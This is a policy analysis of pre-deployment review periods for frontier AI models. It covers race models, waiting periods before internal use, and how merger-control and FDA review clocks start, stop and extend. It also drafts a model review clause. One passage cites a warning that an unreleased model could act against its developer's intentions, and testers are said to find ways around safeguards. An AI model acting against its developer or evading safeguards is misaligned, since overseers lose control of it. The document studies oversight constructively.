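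| Rule (µ = 1, e = 1, no team knows anyone's capability) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 80% |
| Equal wait, nothing done during it | 50% | 80% |
| Review takes back half the time saved by skimping | 0% | 60% |
| Half of all precautions fit into the wait | 50% | 50% |

The 0% is an artefact of the model's simplicity, but the comparison between the rows is informative. The length of the wait does not affect the second row's result, so 90 idle days would discourage racing no more than 30 would.

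An equal wait may also just move the race from the release date to the earlier filing date. Suppose a developer would file for review on day 12 but cuts six days of testing and files on day 6. With a 30-day review, it releases on day 36 instead of day 42, gaining the same six days it would have gained without a review. This race is worse than the original for a developer with a fixed launch date, because the developer has 30 fewer days for everything before filing.

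### Later models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI takes over AI research. Three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but labs that get through this period earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get through it when they race, and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

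The labs race partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and partly because each wants the prize. The prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. These percentages depend on inputs that Gan mostly assumed or took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the ranking of policies is more reliable than the numbers.

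In Gan's model, September's White House accord does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much by going faster. Even a rule that made every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk from 75% to just 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common pace. A review period that preserves the order of arrival would presumably not slow the race either, since the same lab would still win the prize.

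Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about self-restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

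Firms find it harder to refrain from racing when they can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A confidential 30-day review could therefore encourage racing by adding 30 days to the time in which a rival doesn't know about a new model. The reviewer could avoid this by announcing that a model has been submitted.

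That advice seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond over time, which seems more realistic because frontier developers have been releasing competing models for years. But a firm that believes the next model will decide the contest has little reason to think about later rounds.

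The unequal reviews described in the previous section carry another risk if firms that fall behind become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern in a short, stylised race between two players. The analysis was exploratory and can't establish that a player's position caused its next choice. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a review that reverses the order of release would encourage the overtaken firm to take less care with its next model.

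Not every race needs a regulator. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, distinguished the conditions under which safe behaviour is best for the group from those under which it spreads on its own. A rule is useful where safety is best for the group but firms would not choose it by themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it.

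### Why a firm seldom waits alone

In the two-team example, both teams choose s = 0.5 and each wins half the time. If one team becomes completely safe and the other doesn't change, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, and its expected payoff falls by half. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the careless team now wins seven races out of eight. Gan similarly concludes that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule applied to everyone.

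Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allows for this. Since version 3, Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model only if it is ahead of its competitors.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic has probably done both, since Johnson quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that the company had also paused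 the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers.

If the next release is delayed by the full six weeks and no rival waits, Anthropic loses 42 days of its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because its researchers can keep improving their methods before the training run begins. For the same reason, the pause does little to slow AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

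Amodei argues for adopting safety practices first because other companies will copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that it works best for the company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying in the lead makes rivals race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety.

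Amodei's mechanism seems plausible for practices that rivals can adopt with little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is less convincing for a six-week delay, which rivals can exploit as easily as they can copy. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it, and Johnson describes the pause as a nudge towards a larger halt.

### Using a model before its release

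The American reviews concern release, but a developer can use a finished model long before selling it, and the most valuable use may be research on the next model. During a 30-day review, the developer loses 30 days of sales while its engineers keep working with the best model they have. If that model makes them 50% more productive, they do 45 days' worth of work in those 30 days.

The review gives the developer 30 days of exclusive use of the model. Without a review, the developer could still have used it, but everyone else could have bought access too. A smaller company that depends on buying other firms' models loses most from the delay, while a rival with an equally good unreleased model loses little. A rule meant to delay a strong model's release can therefore widen its developer's advantage in research.

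*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public for more than four months and the government's export controls on Fable. Safety is another reason to review what happens inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff could misuse an unreleased model, that the model could act against its developer's intentions, and that thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

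The August framework's limits on employees' access might close some of the gap, but its text has not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits apply to the developer's own researchers.

### The 60-to-90-day proposal

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation to limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, a developer that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

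Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the terms: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety research can apparently go ahead. The promise binds only Anthropic, so this is another case of one firm waiting alone, though a 14-day wait sets it back much less than a 90-day one.

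In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how long the waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei had hoped in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two".

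The delay is this short because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose ten days. If a dozen models each have to wait that long on the way to superintelligence, the total delay is 120 days.

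The result therefore depends on how much better each model is than the last. If new models doubled the speed of research, each 60-day wait would set research back 30 days instead of ten. The result also depends on how many models have to wait. Lifland, using his group's modelling, assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. On those assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

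These estimates roughly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the agreement adds little confidence. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of very wide ranges.

He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six waits would delay that stage by only 84 days.

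A government could limit research directly instead. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. They rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect over the long term. Amodei prefers to block training or release until a developer has matching safeguards. According to Johnson, he thinks this would encourage companies to build safer technology. In the race model, this corresponds to a high f, since a developer that skimped on safety would have to do the missing work later. But somebody has to judge when the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland expects those decisions to be contested. A fixed wait requires much less judgement, but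 it also rewards careful developers much less.

### Starting the wait with a fingerprint

A required wait before internal use is hard to enforce if only the developer knows when it finished a model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses this by having the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together, take longer to find.

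Developers can continue training during the wait. The post argues that a ban on further training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use one named version early to respond to a specific incident, subject to confirmation by the body that sets the rules.

The scheme removes one reason to race. A developer that finishes its safety tests in three days has to wait as long as one that takes all ten, so it gains nothing by rushing them. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where precautions fit into the wait. Developers could still rush to file, but a fingerprint identifies one exact set of weights, so a company can't file an unfinished model and replace it later without starting a new wait. It could file many versions during training and use whichever clears first, though an earlier version would usually be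 less capable.

The proposal also addresses a loophole in Amodei's wording. A company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none had "significantly greater" capabilities. Because annawang's rule compares each model with the last one to complete its wait, the small improvements add up until one of the models has to wait.

### The charge that waiting protects incumbents

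Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

The race models partly support the critics. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less risk, and in Gan's model additional labs make each lab race harder. A regulator that followed this advice would deliberately reduce competition. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

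The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on which model the regulator uses for comparison. Suppose company A already uses a strong model for research, and company B, which has been behind, trains one that is just as good. If the regulator compares B's new model with B's old one, B must wait 60 days to use a model no better than the one A's researchers already use, which protects A. If the regulator compares it with the best model in the industry to have completed its wait, B can start at once, and only a company whose model surpasses that one has to wait. A follower could then gain up to 60 days of research with its newest model while the leader waits and works with its older one.

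Anthropic's 14-day promise covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", which suggests a comparison with the whole industry. A law with that wording would burden the leading company most. It would also require the regulator to measure the capabilities of different companies' models, including unreleased ones.

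## Deciding when the clock starts, pauses and is extended

Two developers subject to the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 could still wait for very different lengths of time. One might have to answer weeks of questions before officials accept its model for review, or lose five days when the testers' connection fails. The review clock is the set of rules that determine which days count towards the limit. Merger control is a useful precedent because merging companies also lose money while they wait, and officials also need time to examine the evidence.

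### The American merger clock

Until the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, American companies often completed mergers before antitrust officials could examine them properly, and courts were reluctant to undo a finished deal. The Act requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then to wait. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the usual wait is 30 days from a complete filing. During that time, the agency handling the case can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The wait then lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Officials issued second requests in 41 (2.1%) of the 1,944 eligible deals reported in the year to September 2025.

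Under the U.S. Code (2017), a filing that omits some of the information the form asks for still starts the clock if the company includes a statement explaining why.

Officials may end the wait early if a company asks, but how often they agree has varied widely. According to the FTC report, they granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests in 2016, none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025. A company with a harmless deal could therefore wait much longer in one year than in another under the same 30-day rule.

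If officials still have questions as day 30 approaches, they must issue a second request or let the deal proceed. Only the companies can give them another 30 days, by withdrawing the filing and submitting it again. The FTC says this sometimes makes a second request unnecessary or narrows it, but guarantees neither. Under the FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025), companies may do this once without a new fee if they withdraw before a second request arrives, they refile within two business days, and the deal has not changed in any material way.

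After a second request, the companies decide when to certify that they have complied. The practice guide *Chapter V. After Responding to the Second Request* treats the timing as a tactical choice, because certifying puts the agency under a 30-day limit. Officials can dispute whether the companies have complied.

To avoid such disputes, the two sides often sign a timing agreement, in which the companies promise to wait longer than the law requires before closing the deal. The FTC's model agreement sets a wait of 60 to 90 days after compliance, which the agency calls "a benchmark and not an upper limit". The companies get only limited certainty in return, because the FTC (2019) agreement binds only the agency's staff, and the commissioners can still challenge the deal after the agreed time. The FTC also warns that companies that limit the staff's time may lose their chance to meet senior officials,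 so a company that needs such a meeting isn't entirely free to refuse an agreement.

In July 2026, the Justice Department published a new model agreement of its own. According to the law firm Morrison & Foerster, negotiations had become so burdensome that more companies were complying without an agreement, which left officials only 30 days to read everything. The new version cuts the promised wait after compliance from 90 days to 60. It also offers an early review of the most important documents, with a meeting within 21 days and an answer within 14 more. But those 35 days begin only after both companies certify that they have handed over the priority documents, and the agreement doesn't limit how many documents officials can designate as priority. If officials then ask for everything else, the early review makes the whole process longer.

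Suppose two companies refile once, receive a second request at the end of the second 30 days, take five months (an invented figure) to comply, and have promised to wait 60 days after that. Including the two days between withdrawing and refiling, their review lasts 30 + 2 + 30 + 150 + 60 = 272 days without anyone missing a deadline. The law firm Akin (2026) reports that reviews with a second request have been getting shorter under the Trump administration.

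### The European merger clock

Under the EU Merger Regulation (2004), the European Commission has 25 working days for its initial review of a merger, known as Phase I. The period starts on the working day after the Commission receives complete information. It increases to 35 working days if the companies offer remedies, such as selling a factory, or if a national authority asks to take over the case.

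If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens Phase II, which lasts 90 working days. Offering remedies on or after day 55 adds 15 working days, and the companies can request or agree to up to 20 more. With all extensions, the two phases last 160 working days, or 32 weeks. The Commission can also stop the clock if it has to order an inspection or issue a formal demand for information because of a company's own failings.

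These limits cover only part of the wait. Cook (2017), in *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation*, measured the time between a deal's public announcement and its formal filing. In cases that ended in Phase I, the average rose from 54 days in 2000 to 83 in 2016. The 25 working days that follow filing are about 35 calendar days, so in 2016 companies spent more than twice as long waiting before the clock started as after. If the wait before an AI review were proportionally as long, a 30-day review would take about 100 days in total.

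Cook found that Phase II cases between 2011 and 2016 took an average of 337 days from announcement to decision, including 127 days before filing. That leaves 210 days after filing. The two basic periods total 115 working days, or 161 calendar days, so extensions and suspensions probably account for most of the remaining 49 days.

Cook is a lawyer who represents merging companies, and his figures include time that companies spent preparing their own papers. Even so, the Belgian competition authority's 2024 figures show a similar pattern. Its simplified cases took 45 working days before filing and eight afterwards, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

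The Commission offers these early talks so that companies can raise problems in confidence. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026) explain in *Merger Control 2026* that, in practice, companies send a draft and wait for officials to signal that it is complete. They say the wait lasts a week or two in simple cases and many months in complex ones. Companies could file sooner, but if officials then declared the filing incomplete, the clock wouldn't have started.

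Officials have reasons to prolong the talks. Cook notes that European courts now expect much more evidence from the Commission, whose major decisions can exceed 500 pages, while its deadlines have barely changed. Some companies also prefer long talks. Those over Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp lasted 191 days. The deal then cleared Phase I, and the long talks may have spared the companies a Phase II investigation.

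Companies can also benefit when the clock stops. Ormosi (2011), in *Tactical Dilatory Practice in Litigation*, examined 214 European merger cases from 1999 to 2009 in which the Commission required changes to the deal. The Commission suspended the clock in 40 of them, for an average of 33 working days and a maximum of 116. When General Electric and Agfa failed to supply information in 2003, the Commission stopped the clock two days into the review and again in July. The companies improved their proposed remedy during the review, and the Commission approved the deal in Phase I after 205 days, although the clock had run for only about 45 of them.

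Ormosi argues that companies sometimes deliberately withhold information to gain time, and that everyone can benefit if the delay avoids a Phase II investigation. This motive is hard to prove because disorganised companies also miss deadlines.

| Device | Who controls it | How companies can abuse it | How officials can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Mainly officials in the EU; in the US, companies certify their own filings | Leave out damaging documents | Keep asking for more before the clock starts |
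| Second request (US) | Officials issue it; companies decide when to comply | Certify too early, so that officials run out of time | Ask for so much that compliance takes months |
| Withdrawing and refiling (US) | Companies | Hold back answers until the second 30 days | Threaten a second request unless the companies refile |
| Stopping the clock (EU) | Officials, after a company's failure | Withhold information to gain time | Set a deadline that the company can't meet |
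| Timing agreement (US) | Both sides | Promise time, then flood officials with documents | Make meetings depend on extra time |

### What counts as a complete AI filing

In Europe, much of the uncounted time builds up because officials decide when a filing is complete. If reviewers of AI models had the same power, they could keep a developer waiting for months before the 30-day review began. It would be safer to publish a list of requirements that anyone could check in a day. The list might include working access to the model, the safeguards and tools customers will get, the developer's own results on tests of dangerous capabilities, and an engineer the testers can call when something breaks.

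The reviewer should be able to check that each item on the list has been supplied without judging its quality. A developer must supply its test results, for example, but the reviewer would decide whether they are good enough during the review itself. The reviewer could have two working days to name a missing item. If it named none in that time, the original filing date would stand.

Reviewers also need some protection. In July 2025, the EU's General Court considered when a national authority's time limit for referring a merger begins. According to Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*, the court held that someone must first send the authority relevant and sufficient information, not simply inform it of the merger. By the same logic, a briefing or a news story about a new model shouldn't start a government's 30 days.

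The contents of the list will be controversial. In February 2025, the FTC introduced a longer merger form to help officials spot problems within the first 30 days. A federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to a form they consider inadequate. AI tests change much faster than merger forms, so a reviewer must be able to update its list. But it should give perhaps 30 days' notice of each update, so that a new requirement doesn't surprise a developer that is about to file.

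A developer might also submit a false filing. Amedisys, a home-health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million after the Justice Department accused it of falsely certifying that it had fully answered a request for documents. If a day's lead were worth $20 million, the invented figure used here, a developer would earn back $1.1 million in about 80 minutes. European fines can reach 1% of a company's annual turnover, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The European Commission can also revoke a clearance that rests on a company's incorrect information, and the usual time limits don't apply to its new decision. A reviewer of AI models could similarly cancel the days gained by a false filing and restart the review.

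### Which version to submit

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, contrasts the nearly finished models that the White House requested in August with early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. An early submission can save a developer time, but only if the tests remain valid for the finished model:

Wait after the model is ready = review days − head start + days of repeated tests

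Suppose a 30-day review starts 20 days before the model is finished, and the testers have to repeat eight days of work on the final version. The developer then waits 30 − 20 + 8 = 18 days with a finished product, instead of 30. If later training changes the model so much that the testers have to repeat all 20 days of tests, the developer still waits 30 days and the testers have wasted 20 days of work.

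Early submission also favours developers that already know the testers. A reasonable compromise is to let every developer submit an early copy, so that testers can set up their equipment and look for obvious problems, but to start the clock only when the intended release version arrives. The reviewer must keep the early copy optional, or developers will face a long process before the clock starts, like the talks that precede filing in Europe.

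### Changes during the review

A fingerprint of the weights, as annawang proposed for internal use, can show that a developer has changed its model but not whether the change matters. Restarting the review after every change would be simple to enforce but would punish developers for fixing problems. If testers find a way around a safeguard on day 20 and the developer repairs it by day 25, a new 30-day review would give the developer a strong incentive to argue that the flaw was never serious.

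European merger law is a better model for handling repairs because it adds ten working days to Phase I when companies offer remedies. An AI reviewer could similarly be guaranteed ten days to test a repair. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took about two weeks, so repairs of this kind can fit into a review.

Other changes to the weights should normally start a new review. The same goes for new tools or weaker safeguards, even if the weights stay the same, because a model that can run code on its own may be much more dangerous than one that can only write it. Some changes will fit no category. Under the European Union (2025) rules for approved medicines, such a change counts as major if the company asks for it to be treated that way or the authority concludes that it should be. Similarly, an AI developer that wasn't sure could request a full review, and the reviewer could insist on one.

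### Updates after release

Developers update released models often, and a 30-day review of each update would overwhelm any testing body. A developer could run a short set of agreed tests on every update and file for a new review only if the scores for dangerous capabilities had risen by more than a set amount. As in annawang's rule, the scores should be compared with those of the last version to complete a review, so that a series of small gains can trigger a new one. If the limit is five points and each update adds two, the third update would need a new review. New tools or weaker safeguards would require a new review regardless of the scores.

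A completed review should also expire. FTC rules give merging companies one year to complete their deal after the waiting period ends. Three months might be long enough for an AI model, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Under European law, if a court annuls the Commission's decision and the Commission must examine the merger again, the companies either update their filing or certify that nothing relevant has changed. A developer that delayed its launch could do the same.

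### Days lost to broken test access

Testers lose review time when they can't access the model. The European rule on stopping the clock applies only when a company is responsible, which suggests how to allocate the lost days. The clock should stop if the developer runs the servers and they fail, but keep running if the government hosts the model in its own high-security environment and that fails. An outside cloud provider's failure should be treated as the failure of whoever hired it.

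For instance, if the developer's servers are down for three days and the government's for four, a 30-day review should end on day 33. If the clock stopped for every failure, the review would end on day 37, and the developer would wait four more days because of the government's failures. A slow connection can disrupt testing as much as a broken one, so a day should count as lost when testers can run fewer than half the agreed queries. Both sides need access to the same log, since a reviewer that had fallen behind might wrongly blame the connection.

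A developer might disrupt reviewers' access to its model to gain time for a repair, much as Ormosi thinks some merging companies stall to gain time. Doing so would delay the model's release.

### A model clause

A clause on these lines could cover the start, pauses and extensions of a 30-day review:

1. The review starts on the day the developer submits the version it intends to release, together with every item on the published list. If the reviewer does not name a missing item in writing within two working days, that date stands.
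2. The clock stops for each day on which a failure for which the developer is responsible leaves testers with less than half of the agreed access. It also stops while the developer is late with an answer that it had at least three working days to give. It does not stop for the reviewer's own failures.
3. If the developer repairs a problem that the reviewer has described in writing, the reviewer has at least ten days to test the repaired version.
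4. The developer and the reviewer may agree in writing to one further extension. Repairs and agreed extensions cannot move the end of the review past day 50, not counting days on which the clock was stopped. A repair that arrives too late for ten days of testing starts a new review.
5. Any other change to the weights, any new tool and any weaker safeguard starts a new 30-day review, unless the reviewer confirms in writing within two working days that its finished tests still apply.

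Suppose a developer submits an early version on day 0 and replaces it with a more capable one on day 25, hoping to release it on day 30. Without a rule on changes, testers would have only five days with the model that the public will use. Under the clause, the result depends on what has changed:

| What the developer does on day 25 | When the review ends |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Day 30 |
| Submits a new version, and the reviewer confirms that its tests still apply | Day 30 |
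| Repairs a flaw that the reviewer described | Day 35 |
| Submits a more capable version | Day 55 |

A rival that waited until day 25 and then filed its finished model would also be free to release it on day 55, so filing early gains the developer no time. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the developer planned the swap, because the date is the same either way. The developer may still have learned something from 25 days of the testers' questions, and the testers have lost most of a month's work. The FTC lets companies refile only once without a new fee, and a reviewer of AI models could similarly charge for a second swap.

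The clause's main weakness is that a developer could present an upgrade as a repair. Doing so would bring the release forward by 20 days, which is worth $400 million at the invented daily rate. Testers can guard against this by running the same capability tests on both versions. A genuine repair should close the flaw and leave the other scores roughly unchanged. If the model has also become noticeably better at hacking, the developer has submitted a new version, and the review should end on day 55.

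## Choosing between one deadline and timelines set by risk

The sample clause above gives every covered model the same 30 days. A regulator could instead set the length of each review by how dangerous the model appears to be, with perhaps 30 days for most models and 90 for the most dangerous. Companies argue about a single deadline once, when the government writes the rule, but with tiers they argue over which one applies each time a company files a model, when everyone already knows whose model it is.

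### One deadline for every model

A single deadline is easy to plan around. A developer that files on March 1 can book computing capacity and brief its customers for a release on March 31. The deadline is also hard to change for a particular company, because no official decides how long each one waits. Every reviewed firm keeps its lead, since equal review days cancel out in the lead formula.

That last advantage depends on all reviews taking the same amount of time, but the 30 days in the June order are only a maximum. To protect leads, the deadline would also have to be a minimum. A developer whose model passed every test by day 12 would then wait another 18 days for no safety reason.

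Choosing the number of days is harder. Suppose ten models come up for review in a year, and eight need 30 days of testing while two need 90.

| Rule | Total days of waiting | Days of waiting after the tests are finished | Models released before the tests are finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days for all | 300 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 days for all | 900 | 480 | 0 |
| 30 or 90 days, with every model sorted correctly | 420 | 0 | 0 |

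Customers bear much of the burden of the 480 wasted days. The 30-day rule avoids that waste but lets through the two models that most needed checking.

American drug law began with a single short deadline for safety reviews. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models much as the government certifies aircraft, recounts how a liquid medicine containing antifreeze killed more than 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress passed a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962 Congress raised the limit to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. An AI deadline based on today's tests may also need to be extended as testing requirements grow.

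An equal deadline can also spread a regulator's mistakes unevenly between large and small firms. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), modelled a regulator who knows less about a product than the firm that submits it. The firm can run experiments in public before it applies. When experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, which can experiment more cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. When experiments are long, the pattern reverses. The model fits the American AI reviews only loosely, because it assumes that the firm does the testing and the regulator can refuse approval.

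### Tiers and the price of a classification

Tiers fit the principle that reviewers should treat equally risky models equally, but they also make market share depend on how each model is classified. If one tier lasts 30 days and the other 90, the classification changes the review time by 60 days, which is worth $1.2 billion in the invented example of firms A and B.

The June order already has two tiers in a sense, because a covered model can wait up to 30 days and other models don't have to wait. If A is just above the classified threshold and B is just below it, a full 30-day review would cut A's 40-day lead to ten days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

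Errors are likely near any boundary. Suppose a model that scores 60 or more on a hacking test goes into the 90-day tier. A's model scores 61 and B's scores 59, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of a random measurement error) of three points. The standard error of the gap between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, roughly twice the gap. The government would have cost A $1.2 billion relative to B, even though there is roughly one chance in three that B's model is really the better hacker.

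Some evidence from medical devices suggests that how regulators classify a product affects its market. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. Where the FDA relaxed its rules, companies developed more and better new technology, more firms entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Innovation rose most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience.

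Device regulation involves much more than waiting, so these effects are weak evidence of how much each day of waiting matters. They do suggest that newcomers would suffer most from a strict AI tier, and that regulators should move a type of model into a lower tier once they understand it. A rule based on fixed scores may not allow that move.

### How the FDA sorts drugs

The FDA has reviewed drugs at two speeds since the 1990s. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency commits to time goals it discusses with the industry. Under FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, reviewers aim to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For a drug whose active ingredient is new to the agency, those months start only after a 60-day filing period, so the company waits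 about 12 months for a standard review or eight for a priority one. Under a newer voucher scheme, the agency aims for reviews of 30 to 60 days, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA compresses drug review timelines in new national priority initiative*.

If the company submits major new material during the review, such as a large safety study, the agency may add three months. It can do so only once in each round of review.

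Priority goes to drugs that treat a serious condition and would be a significant improvement on existing treatments. Under FDA's *Review Designation Policy* (2013), the review team considers every application, whether or not the company has asked for priority, and recommends within 14 days whether to grant priority. A division director then decides. The company hears in writing by day 60 if it has priority and by day 74 if it doesn't.

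Two of the policy's rules would suit AI particularly well. Reviewers may not consider economic factors, such as the drug's likely price. Once they set the timeline, it stays the same for the whole first round, even if the agency approves a competing drug and reconsiders the designation as a result. An AI regulator could similarly rule that a competitor's release never changes how long a review lasts.

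The FDA mostly meets its review deadlines. According to its figures, it met all ten of its review goals for applications from fiscal 2024. For 2025 it was meeting eight of ten, and had so far met every deadline for drugs with new ingredients at both review speeds. So a regulator can reliably meet different deadlines for different tiers, at least when it has many reviewers and most of a year for each product.

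Reviewers of AI models would have far less time to sort them. Fourteen days is about 5% of a ten-month review, and the same share of a 30-day review is a day and a half. In that time, reviewers could do little more than read the developer's own test results and run a few quick tests, which is a weak basis for a decision that makes a 60-day difference.

Risk tiers for AI would also give companies the opposite incentive to drug tiers. Drug companies volunteer evidence that a drug is valuable because priority review speeds up its assessment. A strict AI tier would slow the release of more dangerous models, so no developer would ask for it, and the company that knows most about a model's dangers would have a reason not to disclose them.

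Dangerous models are often valuable. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the programmers who fix them and to the criminals who exploit them. Review timelines set by risk would therefore tend to slow the leading company's best product, whereas priority review for drugs speeds up products expected to bring large benefits. The delay may still be justified, but a regulator should expect the leading company to object every time.

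### Whether the first firm waits longer

Besides tiers, the order of review could make two equally dangerous models wait for different lengths of time. When a model has a new kind of dangerous ability, reviewers may have to invent the tests as they go, and the next developer benefits from that work.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first firm to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the firms that followed it, which implies about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. Stern estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total spent on bringing a new high-risk device to market.

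The delay more likely arose because nobody had yet settled what evidence a company with a new kind of device should provide than because reviewers needed time to understand the technology. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of medical software, notes that Stern separates uncertainty about the technology from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how to present it. Stern found that approval times had little to do with the technology itself.

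Drugs show the reverse, with later entrants to the market for a disease waiting longer for approval. Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, found this pattern among 1,080 drugs with new ingredients that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review. On this logarithmic scale, moving from first to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth.

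Carpenter and colleagues think the pattern is unlikely to come from regulatory capture, in which established firms persuade the agency to hold up their rivals. Differences between diseases seemed to explain much of the pattern, and differences between firms did not. They favour the explanation that patients with no treatment press hard for the first one, then press less once they have it. In their model, later drugs wait longer even when they are better. The sample contains only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it can't show whether later entrants were also more likely to fail.

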